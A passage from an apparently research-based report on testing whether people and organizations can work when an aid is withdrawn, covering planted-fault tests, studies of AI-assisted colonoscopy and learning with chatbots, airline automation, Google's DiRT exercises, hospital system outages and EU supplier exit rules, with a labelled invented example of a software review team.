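Planted images also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 24 percent had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34 percent had at least one of these problems, which were much more common for loose items in a tray (65 percent) than for bags and suitcases (8 percent). Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic. But a screener who has learned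 to spot the fakes will score better than one who hasn't, even if both are equally good at finding real weapons.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records, and no radiologist reported noticing one. Evans and her colleagues suggested that hospitals could use the same method for routine quality checks. A software team that planted faults would need a similar safeguard to keep them from reaching users.

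PERFORMS, a British scheme for people who read breast-screening images, keeps the test separate from daily work. Readers judge sets of known cases, in which cancer is far more common than in ordinary screening, and see how their results compare with their colleagues'. Using a separate set avoids the need for fictitious patients and lets everyone read the same cases. The disadvantage is that readers know they are taking a test and expect to find cancers.

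Neither method tests unaided ability unless the testers also remove the aid. The mammograms that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe planted had been marked by a computer detection program, so the results measured assisted performance. To measure how well it checks changes without the analysis service, the software team would have to switch the service off for the planted changes and for enough sound ones that its absence did not reveal which were planted.

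### Rare errors are easier to miss

The share of faulty cases in a test affects the score. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for an object. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The frequency of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. People may therefore do poorly on a rare class of fault even in a test where faults are common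 overall.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. The radiologists in the hospital study missed 30 percent of the planted cancers during normal work, where about 1 percent of cases showed cancer. Six of them later read the whole set in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways too, though they would have expected radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where the cases seemed to be real patients.

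Part of the explanation is a shift in threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and give up sooner. In the hospital study, the false-alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, though the difference could be due to chance. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but 50 cancers are too few to establish how much of the difference is due to ability. Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the effect to wandering attention.

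People often, but not always, miss more targets when targets are rarer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, and a reviewer who reads code line by line may behave differently, so a software team should check whether its own reviewers miss more defects when defects are rarer.

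If people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, a test in which half the cases are faulty will overestimate the share they would find at work. Planting faults at a realistic rate avoids this but takes much longer. A team that reviews 1,000 changes a month and plants a fault in 1 percent of them needs ten months to collect 100 results, and its skill may change in that time.

A team can use both a separate test and faults planted in live work. A separate test with 100 faulty and 400 sound cases gives a fairly precise d', and its 20 percent share of faults is at least closer to normal work than an even split would be. Occasional planted faults then show how much lower the hit rate is in live work. The team should report the share of faulty cases with each result, because hit rates from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

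Planting also changes the ability it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters and added trials that always contained a target and gave feedback. Students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment, they searched for two different letters. When all the added trials used one letter, detection of that letter improved most and detection of the other did not improve. Becker and colleagues think the planted letter seemed more common, so people looked harder for things that resembled it.

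A software team's good score on planted access-control faults may therefore be partly a result of the planting, and it doesn't show how well the team finds timing faults. Planting several classes of fault in varying amounts would help, as would leaving some reviewers out of the planting program until the formal test. Airport screeners may gain less from planting than the students did. According to CREST's guide to the research, *What Improves People’s Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, planted threat images may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common.

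The right share of faults also depends on how many the aid normally removes. If the analysis service removes most faults before reviewers see a change, they get used to finding few. When the service stops, those faults reach the reviewers. A test of the first days of an interruption should therefore use reviewers straight from ordinary work and give them faults at the rate programmers make them.

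## What have tests without the tool found?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. An AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. When a clinic switches the program off, the doctors, called endoscopists, are in the same position as the software team's reviewers when the analysis service stops.

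In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centers in Poland. The centers installed an AI program in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after installation, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the program.

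Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before installation and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648. The 95 percent interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

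The adenoma detection rate is a less exact measure than the hit rate in a test with planted errors. Nobody knows how many of the patients with no finding had an adenoma, so a drop in the rate could mean that endoscopists missed more adenomas or that fewer of their patients had one. Much of the dispute about the study is over which happened.

### Objections to the Polish study

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues list the main objections to the study by Budzyń and colleagues: the patients before and after differed, the study had only 19 endoscopists and no data on how long they spent looking, and its secondary outcomes did not clearly get worse. Budzyń and colleagues report the facts behind these objections themselves.

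Patients examined after installation were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But 45 percent were men, up from 38 percent, and men have more. After adjusting for sex and age group, Budzyń and colleagues still found the odds of detecting an adenoma 31 percent lower than before. The adjustment was fairly coarse, with only two age groups, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a longer trend could explain part of the fall.

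Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised the possibility of a heavier workload, since tired or hurried doctors may find less. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 before the tool was installed to 1,382 afterward. However, Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed time for the diagnostic examinations they studied. Some of the extra examinations may therefore have replaced screening rather than added to the workload. The centers also took more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

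The secondary outcomes are mixed evidence. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall of about 20 percent was not statistically significant, but it was almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, so it doesn't contradict the main result. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not fall, which suggests that any loss mainly affected detection of less dangerous growths. But the whole comparison included only about 90 advanced adenomas, and the 95 percent interval allows for a fall or a rise of roughly half.

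With 19 endoscopists, a few people can strongly influence the result. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Rates also fell most at the two centers where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be closer to average the next time. Regression could explain why rates fell most at those two centers, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell at all four, since the weaker centers' rates should have tended to rise.

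With the program running, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. This was 2.9 percentage points more than on AI-free days in the same months, but 3.1 points less than before the program was installed. A manager who compared only AI days with AI-free days would conclude that the program was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because using AI had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse at working without it. But both later rates would also be lower if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, and the 3.1-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

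### Was it skill or effort?

Even if the endoscopists missed more adenomas, they may not have become less able to see them. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was running, and another in which doctors reading breast X-rays found less when they expected AI support. Gan and Gan point out that the Polish study's design can't separate a loss of skill from a change in effort.

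This difference matters to an organization planning for an interruption, because doctors who have merely relaxed may recover as soon as they know the program is gone for good, whereas doctors who have lost skill need practice. Data on withdrawal time (how long the endoscopist inspects the bowel while pulling the camera out) would have helped distinguish the two. Shorter inspections would suggest less effort, while fewer findings in the same time would leave lost skill as a possibility.

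*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), gives a third interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might watch less closely for growths and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

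The Polish researchers have become more cautious about their finding. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". Later, in a reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, they and their co-author Yuichi Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and called for better studies to find out whether the effect is real.

### Later colonoscopy studies

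Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after AI is removed entirely. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimeters or more.

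| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was in use, and neither group was significantly worse after it was removed. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the inexperienced group from the first phase to the last. The group's unadjusted detection rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, mostly because a different mix of endoscopists did the examinations. Three of the seven, all with low detection rates from the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

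*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. But the Polish and Norwegian results differ less than they seem to. The Norwegian study didn't find a loss, but it doesn't rule one out. For the experienced Norwegians, the 95 percent interval includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

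Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. If so, the Polish result would be the better guide to the first days of an interruption, and the Norwegian result to the months that follow. The Norwegian results also average each person's last phase over months of work, so a dip in the first week would hardly show.

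The Norwegian program added little or nothing to what the experienced doctors found, so they had less reason to rely on it, and removing it may have done less harm. Every endoscopist also went through the phases in the same order, often over a year or more, and may have gained or lost skill for reasons unrelated to the program.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on the timing explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) observed one center for three years, where half of the examination units had AI. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. As in Poland, the endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout, but their unaided detection rate did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept a higher rate, and the weaker ones showed no significant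 change.

Pedersen and colleagues object that people can improve for many reasons over three years, which could mask a loss. The matching was also imperfect. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and 16 in the others. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. Okumura adds that studies of deskilling vary too much in period, population and method for definite conclusions.

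Unaided detection may fall after AI is introduced, but the evidence so far does not prove it. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Observing similar centers without AI over the same months would also help separate the effect of AI from those of seasons and changing patients.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

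Experiments on learning can show more about causes because researchers randomly assign who gets AI or which kind they get. Fan reviews several and also cites experiments on feedback.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high-school mathematics students practice without AI, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of the same model that gave hints instead of solutions. All later took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems but 17 percent lower on the exam. Those with the hints version scored 127 percent higher in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. Fan notes that the lack of a detectable loss suggests the tutor's design helped but doesn't establish it. Both versions used the same model, so any difference between them came from how the tutor was set up.

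Shen and Tamkin (2026) let some professional software engineers use AI while they learned an unfamiliar code library. These engineers didn't finish the work significantly faster than those who learned without AI, and they scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. The difference in scores was 0.738 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, a typical engineer from the AI group would rank at about the 23rd percentile of the other group.

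Liu and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 participants. AI improved their immediate performance, but they later did worse without it, by about 0.42 standard deviations. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied traditionally.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in an experiment with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 61st percentile of those without access. Most of the gain remained a week later.

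| Experiment | What the researchers randomized | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot, hints version or no AI | 17 percent lower with the ordinary chatbot; no detectable loss with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Access to AI while learning a code library | 17 percent lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Access to AI | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Barcaui | Unrestricted chatbot or traditional study | 11 percentage points lower |
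| Contractor and Reyes | Access to an AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

### What separates the gains from the losses?

How well people do without the tool most likely depends on how much of the thinking they still do themselves when they have it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. Shen and Tamkin studied screen recordings and found that engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn, while those who handed it over tended not to. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

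Fan draws on research into "desirable difficulties", which suggests a plausible mechanism. In that research, people often remember more when practice requires them to recall things, monitor themselves and correct their own errors. An assistant that does these things for a learner makes the task easier but removes some of what would have taught them. The results could be mixed because some groups used AI mostly for explanations and others mostly for answers, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, tests and participants.

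In these three comparisons between styles of use, researchers randomly assigned who got AI, but participants chose how to use it. Stronger or more motivated learners may prefer explanations, and they might have scored higher anyway. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence on this point because it randomly assigned the kind of help students got, but the researchers still controlled only what the tutor offered, not how students used it.

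Two other experiments that Fan describes suggest that less help is not always better. In a pre-registered trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practiced empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measured dimensions. Participants did the task themselves, so the AI's help supported their practice instead of replacing it. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different types of AI feedback over a semester. Students who got specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those who got only prompts to reflect. As Fan reports it, that experiment measured revision rather than unaided ability, but it shows that novices may not know what to do with a prompt that gives no specific directions.

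Data from competitive programming fit the same pattern. Yao (2026) found that signs of heavy reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains among people who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it as a complement. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Fan cites a review of the wider field by Liang and colleagues (2026), in which only 21 percent of 56 studies met minimum requirements for statistical power. Most had too few participants to reliably detect an effect of plausible size. Small studies can miss real losses, and they often exaggerate the effects they do find.

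Research on earlier tools also gives reason to be cautious about predicting harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might be different because it can compose an answer as well as do arithmetic or store information, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

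### Airline pilots

Airlines have used automation for much longer than offices have used generative AI, and simulators let researchers safely test how pilots perform without automation. According to Gan and Gan, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills they need to fly manually. Margondai and colleagues describe those cognitive skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

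This result partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate along with knowledge. A test of hand-flying alone could also make pilots look readier than they are, because a pilot may still be able to hold the aircraft steady but fail to notice that an instrument is wrong. People may therefore keep the ability to do a task longer than the ability to check it.

However, manual skill seems to depend on practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision landing approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found a link between recent flying and manual handling in a simulator. These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a skill can be mostly intact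 on average and still be better in people who use it often. They also help explain why aviation regulators require recent practice as well as a license.

In their reply to critics, the Polish colonoscopy researchers cited Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. As Gan and Gan describe it, the study supports a narrower claim, because it compared pilots with more and less recent practice and did not test the same pilots before and after they began to rely on automation. The pilots it compared may also have differed in other ways, such as the routes they flew.

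### Failing to learn and losing a skill

A low unaided score can mean that people have lost a skill or that they never acquired it. Experiments on learning mostly measure failure to acquire a skill. Suppose students start with a score of 20 on a new topic. After a month, those who practiced without AI score 60, and those who used a chatbot score 50. The chatbot group's score is 17 percent lower, but its members have gained 30 points and may not have lost any skill. They have learned less than they would have without the chatbot.

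Professionals can also learn less when they use the tool. Shen and Tamkin's engineers had lower quiz scores, which show that they learned less about the library but don't show a decline in their general programming ability. A similar result in the software team could mean that experienced reviewers can still check old parts of the service well but aren't learning how new parts work.

The Polish study differs because its endoscopists had all learned the skill long before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues also measured their unaided results before and after AI was introduced, which is the comparison needed to detect a loss. However, patients and conditions may have changed between the two measurements. The studies of pilots also concern trained people, but Gan and Gan's summaries give no measurement from before those pilots began to rely on automation. The summaries therefore show which skills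 were weak or varied with practice, but not how much skill any pilot had lost.

Relying on GPS may also weaken people's ability to navigate. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years. Tracking people over time is more informative than testing them once, but the participants chose how much to use GPS, so those whose sense of direction was already getting worse may have used it more.

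An AI program could help trainee endoscopists learn what an adenoma looks like and also make experienced doctors less attentive when it is off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with AI and others who had trained conventionally. It reported better quality measures in the group trained with AI, but this is weak evidence because the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

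To find out whether juniors are failing to learn, an organization can compare those who train with the tool to similar juniors who train without it. To find out whether seniors are losing skill, it needs their unaided scores from before the tool arrived, or at least repeated unaided scores from now on. An average for the whole team can hide seniors' loss of skill if the tool also helps juniors learn faster.

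Experienced staff who have lost skill may need regular practice with the tool off, while juniors who never acquired it may also need instruction and feedback on their own attempts. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who wrote to the journal alongside van de Sande and colleagues, recommend that trainee endoscopists have periodic sessions without AI, structured assessments, and teaching on growths that are hard to recognize.

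### From individuals to organizations

Almost all of this evidence is about individuals. The learning experiments test people one at a time on prepared tasks, and the pilot studies test flying performance in a simulator. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has had software developers do some of their tasks without AI, but mainly to measure how AI affects their speed. An organization can't combine these results to learn whether it would cope with an interruption, because they don't cover staffing, access to information or the authority to stop unsafe work.

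The colonoscopy studies come closer because they took place during normal work. Pedersen and colleagues withdrew AI from practicing doctors for months, and the Polish centers worked without it on some days. But these withdrawals were planned and removed only one tool. The doctors knew that the AI was off, and the studies did not test whether a clinic could keep up its usual number of examinations if each one took longer.

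Budzyń and colleagues reported that unaided detection fell by 8.4 percentage points at one of the two centers with high starting rates, by 12.1 points at the other, and by less at the remaining two. Each figure combines the results of a few endoscopists. The figures don't show whether the centers differed in how they organized the work, supervised it or responded to poor results. Some of the variation is probably due to chance, because each center had about 200 examinations before installation.

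Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that health-care organizations audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. A clinic could collect both figures during normal work by turning the program off on randomly chosen days, as the switching system in the Polish trial did. Recording inspection time and the number of examinations on those days would show whether the clinic maintains its detection rate by working more slowly.

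## How can a whole organization be tested by removing what it relies on?

A whole-organization exercise removes a named aid and makes the organization keep working with the people, permissions, instructions and equipment it actually has. Tests of individuals leave most of these out. When the software team tests its reviewers one at a time, the testers choose the cases, arrange access to the code and allow enough time. In a real interruption nobody makes these arrangements, so even an excellent reviewer may spend the first day trying to log in.

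Google's reliability engineers started a program of such exercises, called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside Google published in Communications of the ACM, describes an annual event lasting several days in which testers break live systems. They also bar critical staff, experts and leaders from taking part, so the exercise shows what the company can do without particular people or machines.

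In one exercise, testers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California by taking down a data center and disconnecting the campus. The outage disrupted the systems that check logins, and most teams could not get into their workstations. Offices elsewhere had staff skilled enough to take over, but the outage also affected the system needed to redirect alerts to them. The software for tracking internal approvals switched to its backup successfully, but everyone who could give the critical approvals was at the disconnected headquarters, and only they could change who the approvers were.

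Written instructions failed too. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the call could hold only 40. In another test, a data center ran on generators for so long that its staff had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. An observer who recorded only whether the fuel was paid for would have missed that the staff didn't know where to find the procedure.

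None of these problems would show up in a test of an engineer's skill. But the account is Google's own, and it includes no figures on whether real outages became shorter or less frequent as a result.

### What to record

An exercise needs measures that the organization can compare with its standard and with the next exercise. Five cover most of what matters:

- The time until unaided work starts, counted from the moment the aid stops to the first piece of work that staff finish without it. Holding a meeting about the problem doesn't count as starting.
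- The share of normal volume that staff complete each day. Work that goes out without the required check doesn't count as complete.
- The error rate, scored as in an individual test.
- The tasks that staff put off, who decided to put them off, and how long they can wait. Staff can keep the volume high by doing the easy tasks and leaving the urgent ones.
- How long the effort can last. Overtime, a growing backlog and a falling daily volume are all signs that it can't last much longer. A two-day exercise is weak evidence about a six-week interruption.

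The exercise should continue after the aid comes back, because staff may then have to enter days of handwritten records. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of expert views in western Austria, describes the same problem in laboratories. It notes that a system failure removes electronic checks and forces staff to copy information by hand at the same time, so more errors occur and fewer are found. The study calls for tested procedures, a named person who decides whether work goes ahead, and a structured comparison of the records afterwards.

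### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. The software team has ten reviewers and receives 200 changes a week. All ten pass individual unaided tests, in which each finds 90 percent of access-control faults, wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound changes and takes an hour and a half per change. The team's standard for an interruption is to start within one working day, review at least 80 percent of the normal volume, find at least 90 percent of the faults, and keep this up for six weeks.

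One Monday morning, the organizers of an exercise cut the reviewers off from the analysis service for two weeks. The service keeps running, but only the organizers see its reports, so they can stop a dangerous change before it reaches users.

The reviewers' instructions refer to a test server that the company shut down a year ago. Most of the reviewers don't have permission to read the access logs, because the service always read them. Fixing this takes two days. Three of the ten also have duties that nobody else knows how to do, so only seven can review. Each has 15 hours a week to review, enough for ten changes. The seven could review 70 changes in a full week, but they review 42 in the three days that remain. In the second week they raise their hours to 24 each and review 112. By then other departments are complaining, and no reviewer has the authority to hold back a release. Managers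 approve 40 changes that nobody has checked.

| Measure | Standard | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of unaided work | Within 1 working day | After 2 working days | |
| Changes reviewed | 160 (80%) | 42 (21%) | 112 (56%) |
| Planted faults found | 90% | Not tested | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Changes approved unchecked | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Changes waiting at the end of the week | Not set | 158 | 206 |

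If faults are as common in the unchecked changes as in the rest, the reviewers catch 59 percent of all faults in the second week, because they check only 112 of the 152 changes that leave the queue and find 80 percent of the faults in those. Each reviewer finds 90 percent when tested alone. Tiredness may explain the drop from 90 to 80 percent, but with only 20 planted faults it could easily be chance. The evidence for a shortage of reviewers is stronger. At the second week's pace, and with no more unchecked approvals, the backlog would reach 558 changes by the end of the sixth week, nearly three weeks' normal work.

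More training in finding faults would do little for this team. Correcting the instructions and permissions would take almost no effort and save up to two days. If other people learned the three reviewers' extra duties, all ten reviewers could review. At 24 hours a week each, they would review 160 changes, just enough to meet the volume standard. At their normal 15 hours they would review only 100, so the team would still have to find out whether they could work the longer hours for six weeks.

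### Discussion, simulation or live withdrawal

Organizations can run an exercise as a conversation, on a copy of the real system, or on the real system itself. A more realistic exercise can prove more, but it can also do more damage.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top discussion, in which people talk through an interruption | The plan has gaps, such as a decision that nobody has the authority to make | Whether anyone can do the work, and how fast | False confidence |
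| Simulation, in which people do the work on a copy of the system | People can do these tasks at a measured speed and error rate | Whether the real permissions, data and workload would cause trouble | A copy that differs from the real system |
| Live withdrawal, in which the aid goes away during real work | The organization coped, or didn't, under those conditions on those days | Longer, busier or more unusual interruptions | Harm to customers and lost revenue |

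A table-top discussion is still worth having because an hour's conversation can expose some gaps without anyone having to switch off a system. Its weakness is that people answer by citing the plan, which doesn't show whether they could carry it out. Someone at Google could have pointed out in a discussion that there was an emergency communications plan, and everyone might have been satisfied.

Google's live tests occupy hundreds of engineers and operations staff for several days, and according to Communications of the ACM, they have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Google reduces the risk by having a team from different specialties review every test, requiring a plan for undoing each one, and having technical experts in a command center watch for trouble. Testers may first run an untried test in an isolated copy of the system, though the copy's settings can differ so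 much from the real ones that the result is unrealistic. Teams cannot claim a pass in advance, but they can exempt a service they know would not survive. Google counts that service as having failed, which avoids a pointless outage without hiding the weakness.

Few companies could begin with an exercise on that scale, and Google didn't. Its early tests covered individual services and caused no disruption, and some weren't very useful. The larger outages came later, as teams fixed the problems that the smaller tests had exposed.

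A company that wants to test its dependence on an AI assistant could start by removing it from a few kinds of work. *If Your AI Tools Disappeared Tomorrow, Would Anyone Notice?* (Barry, 2026) quotes the consultant Dustin Engel, who recommends choosing five to ten workflows that affect revenue, risk or customers, running them without the tool for a set period and measuring the difference. The article gives no results from such a test. The company would also have to check whether the unaided work meets its standard, and whether employees are using other AI tools, since switching off the official assistant may just move the work to an unofficial one. Barry cites research by Harmonic Security, which found that nearly two-thirds of what employees do with AI on personal accounts is business use.

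### Hospitals without their electronic records

Hospitals have to plan for losing their computer systems because their patients still need care during an outage. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned outage at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. To upgrade its main information system, the hospital shut it down at 2 a.m. for about 90 minutes. Staff had advance notice and used a separate emergency application to look up records and enter prescriptions. They issued 22 prescriptions during the shutdown, and these took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds from issue to completion.

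*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* is a useful example of what to record, including the number of users, each department's requests and the time each step took. It is much weaker evidence that the hospital could manage on a busy afternoon. The staff also had a substitute application, so the shutdown tested whether they could work without the main system but not without computers in general.

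Unplanned failures are harsher. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes the breakdown of a records system in southern Sweden after a planned update. The number of patients arriving did not change, but patients stayed longer at the two larger emergency departments, and the number present doubled at one and rose slightly at the other. At the small rural hospital, neither length of stay nor the number present changed. An average for the region would have hidden these differences among the three departments.

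Staff in Sweden had used their backup routines shortly before, during the planned update. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect could be larger at a less prepared hospital. They also lack workload data from one hospital, where staff were under so much pressure that they judged it unsafe to spend time collecting it. In an exercise, observers with no other duties should record the data, because otherwise it will be missing from the places under most strain.

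A backup plan can work while the organization loses time deciding whether to use it. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) reports that an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London lost its clinical information system for eight hours, but switched to paper and kept its service going. Parts of the network were also failing, and the hospital had no general continuity plan, so it took longer to work out whether the network or the unit's own server was at fault. An exercise doesn't test how well staff can work out what has failed if the organizers tell them.

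Plans that rely on a neighboring organization can also fail. In 2016, a large teaching hospital in England was getting its pathology services from a nearby hospital when the electronic pathology system failed for three weeks. According to *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, the failure affected both hospitals and strained health care across the area. A test that switches off only one hospital's system would make the arrangement look safer than it is.

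These cases measure how well hospitals work without records systems. They provide little evidence of whether doctors can still diagnose unaided, because a doctor may know what to do but still be waiting for a blood result.

### Leaving a supplier

EU financial regulation requires firms to prepare for losing a supplier and to test their plans. Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022) requires banks and other financial firms to be able to leave a technology contract without disrupting their business, breaching other rules or harming their service to clients. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data. Their exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically".

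The word "sufficiently" leaves much of the decision about how to test the plan to firms and their supervisors. A firm might talk through the plan, move a copy of the data to another supplier, or run a real service there for a week. Only running the service would show that the firm could still serve its clients. Even then, moving to another supplier shows only that the firm can manage without the first one. The firm may be no more able than before to do the work itself or to judge whether the new supplier does it well.

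*Developing DORA-Compliant Exit Strategies for Banks*, a page by the software vendor Kiteworks, describes Britain's rules on exit planning, known as SS2/21, as comparable to the EU's. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes a planned exit from a stressed one, such as when the supplier has become insolvent. In a planned exit, the old supplier's engineers can explain the system and export the data. A test of a stressed exit should keep those engineers out, as Google keeps out its own experts, and use only the documents and data that the bank already holds.

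### Production that is rarely needed

An organization can't withdraw an aid from work it no longer does. If it may need to make something again after many years, the only convincing test is to make some. The US nuclear weapons program learned this when it needed Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish the W76 submarine missile warhead.

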